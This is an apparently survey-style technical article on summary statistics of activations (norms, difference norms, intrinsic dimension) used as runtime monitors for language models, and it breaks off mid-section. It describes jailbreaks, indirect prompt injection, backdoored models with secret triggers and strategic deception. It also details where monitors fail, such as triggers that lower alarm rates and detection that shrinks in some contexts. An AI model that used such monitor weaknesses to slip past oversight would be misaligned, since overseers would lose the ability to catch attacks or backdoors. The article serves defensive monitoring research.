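# Summary statistics of activation geometry as runtime monitors for language models

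## What an activation monitor reads and how it is judged

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, selects one, appends it and repeats the process. To make each prediction, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which users never see. An activation monitor is a program that examines these numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they indicate a problem, such as a user trying to get around the model's safety training.

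The usual activation monitor is a trained probe, a small classifier that engineers fit to activations using labelled examples of the behaviour they want to catch. A summary statistic instead uses a fixed formula to turn the activations into one number or a short list of numbers, such as how long the vectors are, how many directions they spread over, or how uncertain the model's intermediate predictions are. This is attractive because nobody has to collect attacks beforehand, but some of these formulas take more computation than a probe does.

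A developer could instead have a second language model read every request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that this can double the cost of a service, whereas the activations already exist once the model has processed the prompt. The two approaches may also complement each other, since *Activation Monitoring*, a comparison of probes with text classifiers, found that their errors were uncorrelated. A company that serves a model can read its activations, but this option isn't available to customers who only send and receive text.

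### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many experiments on activation monitors use Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and that each token covers an average of 3.94 characters in a sample of English text. The model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, then updates all the vectors at each of its 32 layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or here, an activation.

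One token yields 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, a little over a page of English, yields 131 million. Nobody can set an alarm threshold on that many numbers at once, so every monitor needs a rule that reduces them to a score.

Layers add to a token's vector and do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Within a layer, an attention step copies information over from other tokens (in models like Llama, only from earlier ones), and then a small network, the MLP, works on each token separately. For token $t$ at layer $\ell$ this gives

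$$h_{t,\ell+1} = h_{t,\ell} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Several monitors use this arithmetic by subtracting one layer's hidden state from the next, which leaves exactly what the layer in between contributed. Some monitors read only the hidden state of a prompt's last token, which can reflect the whole prompt because attention carries information forward. Elhage and colleagues also observe that the residual stream has no preferred axes, meaning that one could rotate all the vectors and adjust the matrices that act on them without changing what the model does. Such a rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the distances between them, but not statistics that treat each of the 4,096 coordinates separately. The values of those statistics therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

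### Which activations go into the formula

The number of directions in which activations vary is defined only for a specified population of activations. Researchers use four different populations, often under the same name.

One thing a monitor can read is the token cloud, the hidden states of all tokens of one prompt at one layer. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, treat a prompt of 1,024 tokens as 1,024 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions and estimate how many dimensions the cloud occupies. They truncated every prompt to the same length to rule out length effects. They consider about 500 tokens the minimum for a reliable estimate, and a one-sentence request supplies only a few dozen. The cloud also leaves out the order of the tokens. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What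 Intermediate Layers Know*, also read all the tokens of a prompt, but they keep the order and measure whether the model's uncertainty drifts up or down from the first token to the last.

A sliding window covers the most recent tokens as the model generates them. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) concatenates each token's hidden states from several layers, stacks the resulting vectors into a matrix, and recomputes the statistics as generation proceeds. The monitor can stop an answer that is going wrong, but it has no data to use before the answer starts.

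A monitor can also follow a single token through the layers. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) take the last token of the prompt, compute the difference between its activations at each pair of neighbouring layers, and score how abnormal the sequence of differences is. For Llama 3 8B, this produces 32 difference vectors per request regardless of prompt length, and the monitor decides before the model generates any output.

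Finally, a researcher can pool many prompts, typically by keeping only the last token of each. A pool cannot score a single request as it arrives, because one request contributes only one point, which has no spread or dimension. A token cloud, a sliding window or a path through the layers can score a single request because each contains many points. Engineers can still use the pool as a baseline. They record the average and the normal variation over many ordinary prompts, then measure how far a new hidden state lies from them.

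Mixing up these populations leads to contradictions. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a prompt raised the intrinsic dimension of its token cloud, whereas earlier work on the pooled last tokens of many prompts had found that shuffling lowered the dimension. Both findings can be right because the clouds consist of different points, but someone who applied the pooled result to a monitor for single prompts would set the alarm to detect a fall in dimension when shuffling causes a rise.

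### The events a monitor should catch

Developers want warning of several different problems. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user tries to get around restrictions on the model's outputs, such as its refusal to help with a crime. Common methods are role-play scripts that give the model a lawless persona, and strings of odd characters that an optimisation program has found to work. Prompt injection exploits applications that put untrusted text in the same prompt as their trusted instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker plants an instruction in an email or web page that the model will later process, rather than prompting the model directly.

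An attacker plants a backdoor in the model itself by tampering with its training. The model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the input, then switches to behaviour the attacker chose. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecGuard* that a buyer can audit a model for backdoors before deployment, but that runtime monitoring remains important when a model changes often.

Deception is the hardest of these events to define. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone to accomplish some outcome. This excludes plain errors, hallucinations (fluent inventions) and false statements made without intent to deceive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adds the condition that the model must itself consider the belief it is trying to cause false.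 Both definitions require experimenters to judge what a model believes or intends, which they cannot simply look up.

Distribution shift means that inputs differ from those on which engineers built or tested the system, and it can happen without an attacker. Ettori and colleagues used everyday web questions as the normal case and questions about European law as the shifted one. In that test, a lawyer's legitimate question about European law would count as an anomaly.

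### Unusual inputs and harmful behaviour

The lawyer illustrates a problem throughout the field. Most summary statistics measure, at best, how unusual an activation pattern is, but operators usually care about harm. Harmless behavior can produce unusual activations, and harmful behavior can produce typical ones.

An attack can look unusual to a monitor and still fail. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) sorts responses to jailbreak prompts into harmful completions, benign completions and disrupted output, such as repetitive or incoherent text. A monitor that flags all three detects jailbreak prompts but does not predict their outcomes. Nikolenko and colleagues state that they do not check whether a prompt elicits a forbidden answer, so their scores apply to attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed.

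Harmful requests can also look like ordinary ones. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test domain partly because malicious requests closely resemble the valuable questions defenders ask. Researchers call these harmless lookalikes hard negatives. A monitor that has only had to distinguish jailbreaks from small talk may fail on them.

As a control, Min and colleagues submitted 100 plainly harmful requests without adversarial framing alongside their jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B the monitor flagged 27% of these requests, compared with at least 92% of jailbreaks from a well-known family of role-play scripts, so on that model it was reacting mainly to the framing. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged 92% of the plain requests. Min and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model distinguishes harmful content even without adversarial framing, but it may equally be that harmful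 requests were rare among the 200 ordinary examples that defined normality. Their injection tests also suggest that the monitor reacts to what is unusual in context. It flagged malicious code planted in an email every time, but when the code was planted among questions about code, the detection rate on Llama 3 8B fell to 43%. The rate on Qwen2.5-14B was still 100%, so context does not fully explain the results.

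A monitor can succeed for a reason unrelated to the behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) studies models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule of thumb when the name is Bob. A detector that had learned only what Alice prompts look like could do well by flagging any prompt without that name. When the experimenters replaced the two names with 16 names of each type and tested on names the detector had not been trained on, detection got worse or failed to improve on every dataset but one.

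### Fixed formulas, calibrated formulas and classifiers

Monitors also differ in how much data they need before they can run, and the word "training-free" hides some of this.

The simplest monitor computes a statistic with a fixed formula and raises an alarm if the value exceeds a threshold. Nikolenko and colleagues come close to this design, using each of their entropy features directly as a score without training anything. But in jailbreak prompts the model's uncertainty tends to fall from token to token in Llama and Qwen and to rise in Gemma, and they had to establish this on separate data for each model. Someone without any examples of jailbreaks could compute the statistic but would not know whether a high or a low value indicated one.

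A calibrated formula avoids this problem by using clean examples to define what is normal. Min and colleagues run 200 clean examples through the model and record the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate of every difference vector. They then set the threshold so that about 10% of clean inputs would exceed it. Calibration uses no attacks, and a large deviation in any direction counts as suspicious. But the scores depend on the calibration set, so an innocent request unlike anything in it will score high. Johnston and colleagues fit most of their detectors to trusted data only, and concluded that none of them worked across all models and tasks.

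A classifier needs labelled examples of both kinds. The simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe is the linear probe, which learns one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state. The probe multiplies each token's hidden state by these weights, averages the results over the prompt, converts the average to a value between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if that value exceeds a threshold. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, the probe has 4,096 weights and a constant. Google DeepMind has deployed related probes in Gemini, its public model. These probes are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. For example, probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

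Many published results on "activation geometry" come from hybrid monitors, which feed statistics computed by fixed formulas into a model trained on labelled data. Ettori and colleagues train a recurrent neural network on 22 spectral statistics. Viswanathan and colleagues train a linear classifier on the intrinsic dimensions of all layers and report 90 to 95% accuracy at telling malicious from benign prompts. Such results show that the statistics contain information about the attack, but not that they would work as alarms on their own, since the trained model had labels to learn from.

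### Counting hits and false alarms

Each of these designs produces a score and compares it with a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks (or other target events) that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other over all possible thresholds, and the area under it (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number.

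The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A value below 0.5 means that normal inputs tend to score higher than attacks, and flipping the score's sign would turn 0.2 into 0.8. Suppose two monitors each score three attacks and the same four normal inputs, and both give the normal inputs scores of 7, 4, 2 and 1. There are then 3 × 4 = 12 pairs to compare for each monitor.

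| | Attack scores | Pairs in the right order | AUROC | Attacks caught, alarm above 4 | Attacks caught, alarm above 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 9, 6, 5 | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Monitor B | 9, 8, 3 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 10/12 ≈ 0.83 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Setting the alarm threshold at 4 gives a false positive rate of 25%, because one in four normal inputs scores above it. Raising the threshold to 7 eliminates these false alarms. Monitors A and B have the same AUROC, but B suits an operator who can tolerate no false alarms, while A suits one who must catch every attack. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no service would use, so researchers like it for comparing signals, but operators need more information. When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false.

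Unlike AUROC, accuracy (the share of verdicts that are correct) depends on the mix of attacks and normal inputs in the test, so an accuracy of 90% is not comparable to an AUROC of 0.90.

Security papers often report an attack success rate instead. Min and colleagues define it as the fraction of misbehaviour-inducing inputs that get past the detector, which is 1 minus the true positive rate. Many jailbreak papers use the same term for the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer, which can be lower because a model may refuse a request that its monitor let through. Neither measure includes false alarms. Against backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B, Min and colleagues report a mean attack success rate of 0.9%, but the monitor also blocks 15.2% of clean prompts on average.

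## Activation norms

The norm of a hidden state is its Euclidean length. For a hidden state $h$ with coordinates $h_1, \dots, h_d$,

$$\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}.$$

Computing the norm for one token at one layer of Llama 3 8B takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, practically the same as a linear probe. Unlike a probe, the norm has no weights to learn. It also does not depend on the arbitrary choice of axes.

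The weakness of a norm monitor is that it ignores direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) point about 53 degrees apart, but both have length 5, so no threshold on the norm can separate them. A linear probe with the weights (0, 1) would separate them, because it would score them 4 and 0.

### Which length to measure

The simplest choice is the activation norm at the prompt's last token, which gives one number per layer. Together these numbers form a profile, which has 32 entries for Llama 3 8B.

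A "token average" can mean either the average length of the tokens' hidden states or the length of their average vector. If a prompt has two tokens with hidden states (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average length is 5, but the average vector is (3, 0), which has length 3. Averaging the vectors first lets opposite components cancel, so the result also depends on how well the tokens agree in direction.

The norm of a difference compares two models. If someone has fine-tuned a public base model, an auditor can run both versions on the same prompt $p$ and compute

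$$\|h_{\text{fine-tuned}}(p) - h_{\text{base}}(p)\|_2.$$

This version detects changes of direction. If the base model produces the activation (3, 4) and the fine-tuned model produces (5, 0), both activations have norm 5, but their difference is (2, −4), which has norm $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$.

### Innocent reasons for a large norm

Norms tend to grow with depth. When a layer adds an update $u$ to the hidden state $h$, the new squared length is

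$$\|h + u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot u + \|u\|^2,$$

so the vector gets longer unless the update points backwards far enough to cancel the last term. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out a simplified case in which every layer contributes an independent random vector of length 1. After $L$ layers the expected squared length is $L$, which makes the norm about 4 after 16 layers and 8 after 64. Real growth can be faster. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a layer's output often lines up with its input, and that early in training the norm can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In their experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a design that keeps growth in check. A monitor therefore needs a separate threshold for each layer.

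Growth in the norm across layers also makes the contributions of late layers harder to detect. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layer contributions, relative to the running total, drop sharply near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers. An abnormal contribution from a late layer may therefore barely change the norm. Min and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the changes between layers, scaled by their normal variation.

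A few outlier dimensions, coordinates with far larger values than the rest, can dominate the norm of a single vector. Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional hidden state is 1,000 and all the others are 1. Doubling all the others would raise the norm by only 0.6%.

Extremely large activations are called massive activations. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they appear only in intermediate layers and often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) locates them in a few coordinates of the first token, or of other tokens with little meaning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) identifies the MLP as their main source and reports that the affected token's activations can be hundreds or thousands of times as large as those of other tokens.

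A massive activation at the first token distorts a simple average of norms over tokens. If the first token has norm 1,000 and every other token has norm 1, the average is 11 for a prompt of 100 tokens and 6 for a prompt of 200, so the monitor would mostly measure prompt length. In models like Llama, the first token also receives no information from later ones. If every prompt opens with the same start marker, that token's hidden state is always the same and can't reveal an attack. Excluding the first token helps, but other tokens may have massive activations too.

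Ordinary differences between texts also matter. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured last-token norms in seven models, using 40 short, tightly constrained questions for each. The standard deviation was only 2.3 to 3.6% of the mean. If an operator calibrated on prompts that similar, an alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would be only about 7 to 11% above it.

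Changing the language can change the norm much more than that. For responses from Qwen3-32B, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports mean norms at layer 32 ranging from 123.2 for Greek to 183.8 for Chinese. The norms tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) links larger norms to reasoning in the Qwen-3 family. So an alarm calibrated on English small talk might go off for a conversation in Chinese or a difficult mathematics problem.

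### What the next layer receives

Normalisation gives a more basic reason to doubt the norm as a sign of misbehaviour. In most current language models, each attention step and each MLP receives a rescaled copy of the hidden state. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then applies learned scaling factors. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) therefore become essentially the same input to the next step. The model also normalises the last hidden state before turning it into next-token probabilities, so doubling that state's length would leave the prediction essentially unchanged.

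Length still matters indirectly, because each layer adds its update to the original vector in the residual stream, not to the rescaled copy. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a hidden state of length 5 by 45 degrees, but it turns a hidden state of length 50 by only about 6 degrees.

In most experiments that alter hidden states, direction matters more than norm. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), rotating a hidden state towards a direction associated with solving the task raised accuracy from 54% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B. When the state was instead replaced with a target vector, scaling that vector from half to four times its original length kept accuracy between 83% and 87% in the two models tested.

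*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compared changes to the hidden state's direction with changes to its norm that moved it equally far. In the Pythia models studied, changing the direction did up to 42.9 times more damage to next-token prediction. But changing the norm did more damage to subject-verb agreement, reducing accuracy by 20.4%, compared with 1.6% for direction. The norm therefore carries some information, but this result gives no reason to expect that it tracks harmful intent.

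### Tests of the plain norm

Researchers have rarely tested the plain norm as an alarm for jailbreaks, backdoor triggers or unfamiliar text. In the closest recent experiment, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained linear probes on four datasets of concepts, none of them jailbreaks. Probes on hidden states rescaled to length 1 worked almost as well as probes on the full states, while probes on the norm alone stayed near chance in every model. The probes were trained with labels, which a label-free alarm would not have. However, a linear probe on one number can only learn a single cut-off, so it would miss a concept that made some norms unusually high and others unusually low.

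*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) tested two Llama models on prompts that contradicted what they had learned in training. The skewness of the hidden states differed between cases where the models followed the prompt and cases where they followed their memory, but the norms did not differ significantly.

For jailbreaks, the most direct evidence is a visual comparison by Kadali and Papalexakis in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*. They computed the norm of every token at every layer, averaged the norms at each token position separately for benign and jailbreak prompts, and plotted the logarithms as heatmaps. The two heatmaps looked broadly similar, especially for Llama and Mistral, but subtracting one from the other revealed consistent differences confined to particular places.

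They did not test the norm alone as a detector, so the heatmaps give no detection rate or false positive rate for it. Their detection scores come from a classifier trained on labelled prompts, using 20 features per prompt that a tensor decomposition extracted from the full activations. Differences between averages are also weak evidence about single prompts, since the two groups may overlap almost completely.

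Prompt length could explain part of the pattern. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several anomaly scores on the same public jailbreak collection. One score's AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.455 when Saghir compared only prompts of similar length. Another score improved under the same control, so length does not explain every apparent success. Saghir did not test the raw norm, but position-by-position comparisons of magnitude also need to control for length.

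The direction of activations, which a norm monitor discards, looks more promising than their norm. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.90 for separating harmful from normal prompts in small Qwen models, using an angle-based score calibrated on about 100 safe prompts.

### The difference norm on poisoned models

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the difference norm as an alarm and measured its errors, as a baseline for their own backdoor detector. They ran their tests on five published models, trojan1 to trojan5, whose makers had poisoned the human-feedback training. Each model is meant to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger.

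For each prompt, they ran the poisoned model and its base model and took the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations just before the first word of the answer. They avoided late layers, which worked less well, probably because those layers are closely tied to the choice of the next word. They also avoided reading every token, because massive activations would have skewed the result.

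To set the threshold, they computed the difference norm for 5,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. An input raised an alarm if its norm exceeded the 98th percentile of these values by more than 0.01. They then tested the monitor on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with and without the trigger, and on ordinary exam questions from MMLU.

| Share of inputs flagged | trojan1 | trojan2 | trojan3 | trojan4 | trojan5 |
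|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with the trigger | 97.4% | 96.5% | 11.5% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Harmful requests without the trigger | 39.0% | 84.7% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 69.7% |
| WildChat prompts | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| MMLU questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

The monitor flags 39 to 85% of harmful requests that contain no trigger. These are false alarms for a backdoor monitor, though it appears to raise few of them on WildChat and MMLU. It catches nearly every trigger on trojan1 and trojan2, but on the other three models, adding the trigger made an alarm less likely. Raising the alarm on small differences instead of large ones would not solve this, because the trigger has the opposite effect on trojan1 and trojan2.

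Zhong and Raghunathan's explanation is that safety training also produces large differences. Fine-tuning both taught these models to refuse harmful requests and planted the backdoor, and the norm does not show which of the two caused a difference. Poisoning produces the larger difference in trojan1, but safety training does in trojan3. A trigger that switches off refusal may even bring the model closer to its base version, which would explain the reversed results.

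At a 2% false positive rate, the norm baseline caught more triggers than BEAT, a detector that does not read activations, on four of the five models. Zhong and Raghunathan's method did much better, flagging 98.7 to 100% of triggered prompts with under 2% false positives. It compares activations with the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most, so it can distinguish causes that have the same effect on the norm.

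The difference norm also requires a lot of computation, although it needs no labels. The operator must run the base model on every prompt, at least as far as the middle layer. For a model with 7 billion weights, running half the model at about two operations per weight adds roughly 7 billion operations per token, compared with about 8,000 for a linear probe.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to remove the harmless differences between a suspect model and a clean public model before measuring what remained. They fine-tuned the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 benign prompts, then summed the norms of the activation differences over all layers. Since those prompts were unlikely to contain the trigger, the clean model would learn the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not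 its backdoor.

This worked on two of the models on which the simpler baseline had failed. Triggered prompts scored on average 28 standard deviations above benign prompts on trojan3 and 34 on trojan5. But similar prompts without the trigger scored 7.3 and 5.6 standard deviations above benign ones, so an alarm set near the top of the benign range would tend to flag them too. Haselhorst and his co-authors acknowledge that two models may simply handle refusals differently. They designed the method for a human auditor to use before deployment, and it requires a new fine-tuning run for every suspect model.

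## Intrinsic dimension of a prompt's activations

Intrinsic dimension describes how the hidden states of a prompt lie relative to one another, whereas the norm describes one hidden state at a time. It is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within a cloud of points, and it can be far smaller than the number of coordinates used to record each point. For example, a sheet of paper rolled into a scroll takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two numbers, the distances along and across the sheet, specify any point on it.

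For a prompt, the points are the activations of its tokens at one layer. In Llama 3 8B, each point has 4,096 coordinates, but estimates of the intrinsic dimension are around 10. This number might change if an attack's activations are arranged differently from those of ordinary text. A monitor could compute it before the model starts its answer.

### From distances to a dimension

Doubling the radius multiplies a circle's area by 4, a sphere's volume by 8, and the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball by $2^d$. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume therefore lies close to its surface. A point's two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away in high dimensions, while in low dimensions one is often much closer than the other.

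Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, turned this into an estimator that needs only two distances per point. For token $i$, let $r_{i,1}$ be the distance to the nearest other token, $r_{i,2}$ the distance to the second nearest, and $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$ their ratio, which is at least 1. Suppose that points are equally dense everywhere out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_{i,2}$. The ratio exceeds some number $x$ when the nearest neighbour falls inside a smaller ball of radius $r_{i,2}/x$, which has a share $x^{-d}$ of the volume. This gives

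$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-d-1},$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the ratio. The density of the points has dropped out. The overall scale has dropped out too, since doubling every distance leaves the ratios unchanged.

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most probable. If the ratios of $N$ tokens are independent, their log-likelihood is $N \log d - (d+1)\sum \log \mu_i$. Setting its derivative, $N/d - \sum \log \mu_i$, to zero gives

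$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}.$$

For four tokens with ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.08, the natural logarithms of the ratios are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182 and 0.077. They add up to 0.403, so the estimate is 4/0.403 ≈ 9.9. Leaving out the token with ratio 1.20 would raise it to 13.6, so four tokens are too few for a reliable estimate.

Very short distances are also sensitive to noise. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, placed 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three dimensions and added a little random noise. One number specifies a position on the curve, but the two-neighbour method gave a dimension of 2.99, because at the smallest distances the noise spreads the points in every direction. Their remedy, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator (GRIDE), compares the distances to two neighbours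 further out, the $n_1$-th and the $n_2$-th. The ratio $\mu = r_{i,n_2}/r_{i,n_1}$ then has the density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{n_2 - n_1 - 1}}{\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}\,B(n_2 - n_1,\, n_1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant here. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ this is the earlier formula. For neighbours further out, a computer generally has to search for the $d$ that maximises the likelihood.

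Viswanathan and colleagues use the distances to each token's second and fourth neighbours. This requires the density of points to be constant out to the fourth neighbour, and their check suggests that around a typical token it stays roughly constant out to about 20 neighbours. Massive activations can dominate an average norm, but they barely affect this estimate, because a token far from all the others contributes only one of the $N$ ratios, and that ratio is close to 1.

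### How many tokens an estimate needs

Under the two-neighbour model, an estimate $\hat{d}$ from $N$ independent values of $\mu$ has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is because $\log \mu$ follows an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are both $1/d$. The average of $N$ independent values of $\log \mu$ therefore has a standard deviation of $1/(d\sqrt{N})$, which is $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its mean. Since $\hat{d}$ is the reciprocal of this average, it has about the same relative error.

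| Tokens in the prompt | Relative error | Typical estimates if the true dimension is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 8 to 12 |
| 100 | 10% | 9 to 11 |
| 400 | 5% | 9.5 to 10.5 |
| 1,024 | 3% | 9.7 to 10.3 |

If an attack raised the dimension from 10 to 11, the difference would be one standard error at 100 tokens, which random variation often produces. It would take about 400 tokens for the difference to reach two standard errors. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the dimensions of neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so measuring all 32 layers helps less than 32 independent measurements would.

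The rule is only approximate, because tokens share neighbours and so their ratios are not independent. Denti and colleagues showed in simulations that using more distant neighbours reduces the random error, but this helps little with a short prompt. In a prompt of 25 tokens, a token's fourth-nearest neighbour is already a sixth of the way through the other 24 ranked by distance, and there is little reason to expect even density that far out. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) used a different estimator and still excluded texts under 150 tokens, because the results for short texts varied too much.

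In a long prompt, a short attack may change the estimate too little to be detected. Suppose a 1,000-token email contains a planted instruction of 30 tokens. If the dimension were 10 around the ordinary tokens and 20 around the planted ones, the two-neighbour formula would give 1,000/(970/10 + 30/20) ≈ 10.15 for the whole email. The instruction would therefore raise the estimate by only about 0.15, which is less than the random error of about 0.3 at that length.

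### Layers, shuffled text and surprisal

For their main experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues took the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts from the Pile, a public collection of training text from 22 sources. They ran these excerpts through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. The estimated dimension rose over the first layers, peaked in the early to middle layers and then fell. Two other estimators gave the same general pattern.

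They then cut each prompt into blocks and shuffled them, going from four blocks of 256 tokens down to single tokens. The peak rose as the blocks got smaller. Since shuffling keeps the same tokens, a change in vocabulary cannot explain the rise. Their explanation is that the tokens of a coherent text share meaning, which confines the cloud to fewer directions.

In a second test, on Wikipedia text, they kept the word order but replaced between 10% and 100% of the words with random ones. The dimension had already risen at 10%, and it levelled off at around 40 to 60%. This is weaker evidence that dimension tracks meaning, because random words also make a text less repetitive. Pedashenko and colleagues found that dimension rises with the variety of words in a text and falls when sentences repeat each other's words. They also found that changes that destroyed the meaning but preserved the pattern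 of repetition had little effect on the dimension.

These results suggest that a monitor might detect an attack string of odd characters, which resembles shuffled text. They give less reason to expect it to detect a role-play script in fluent English.

Dimension also tends to be higher for text that the model predicts poorly. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so unexpected tokens have high surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged surprisal over each prompt and found that prompts with higher surprisal had higher dimension in all four models, from the early layers on. In OPT, the rank correlation was 0.69 with the two-neighbour estimator and 0.73 with the fourth and eighth neighbours. The model's predictions therefore provide part of the information in the dimension, without a search for neighbours.

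### The argument from dimension to entropy

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation through the last steps of the model's computation. A linear map turns the final hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The log dimensions before and after this map have a correlation of 0.98. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities is the expected surprisal under the model's predictions, and over a long prompt it nearly equals the actual average surprisal. The remaining link is between the dimension of the logits and the entropy, for which they measured a correlation of 0.6 in Llama.

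They support this link with a toy example. Suppose that only $K$ tokens can ever come next, and that every probability distribution over them is equally likely. These distributions form a simplex, which is a line segment for two tokens, a triangle for three, and in general a shape with $K - 1$ dimensions. The expected entropy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{K} \approx \log K - 0.42 \quad \text{for large } K.$$

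The entropy is 1.93 for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20. Doubling the number of tokens roughly doubles the dimension and adds about 0.7 to the entropy, so entropy grows with the logarithm of the dimension.

The argument depends on the predictions filling the simplex evenly. A model could instead make confident predictions of many different tokens. Its distributions would then all lie near the corners, and the cloud would extend in many directions while the entropy stayed low. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may fail for other shapes.

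Pedashenko and colleagues argue that dimension depends only on where the hidden states lie, whereas entropy also depends on where they lie relative to the vectors that represent the vocabulary. If the vectors for many synonyms lie near a hidden state, the model spreads its probability over them and entropy rises, but the geometry of the hidden states stays the same. In their data, dimension and entropy were essentially uncorrelated after controlling for text length. Length can't explain the correlation that Viswanathan and colleagues found, since all their prompts had 1,024 tokens. The two groups used different estimators, models and texts, so either result may be specific to its setting.

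At intermediate layers, the correlation between dimension and prediction entropy depends on the model. Viswanathan and colleagues computed this entropy with the tuned lens, a set of small trained maps that convert an intermediate layer's hidden states into next-token predictions. They found a positive correlation from the early layers on in GPT-2 models and from the middle layers on in Pythia. In Llama the correlation was about −0.5 around layer 20, which they do not explain.

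### Why pooled last tokens behave differently

Earlier studies pooled the last tokens of many prompts and found that shuffling lowers the intrinsic dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced both effects in Llama, so a difference between models does not explain the different results. To build the pool, they took a sequence of about 20 tokens from each of the 2,244 prompts and kept only the last token's hidden state.

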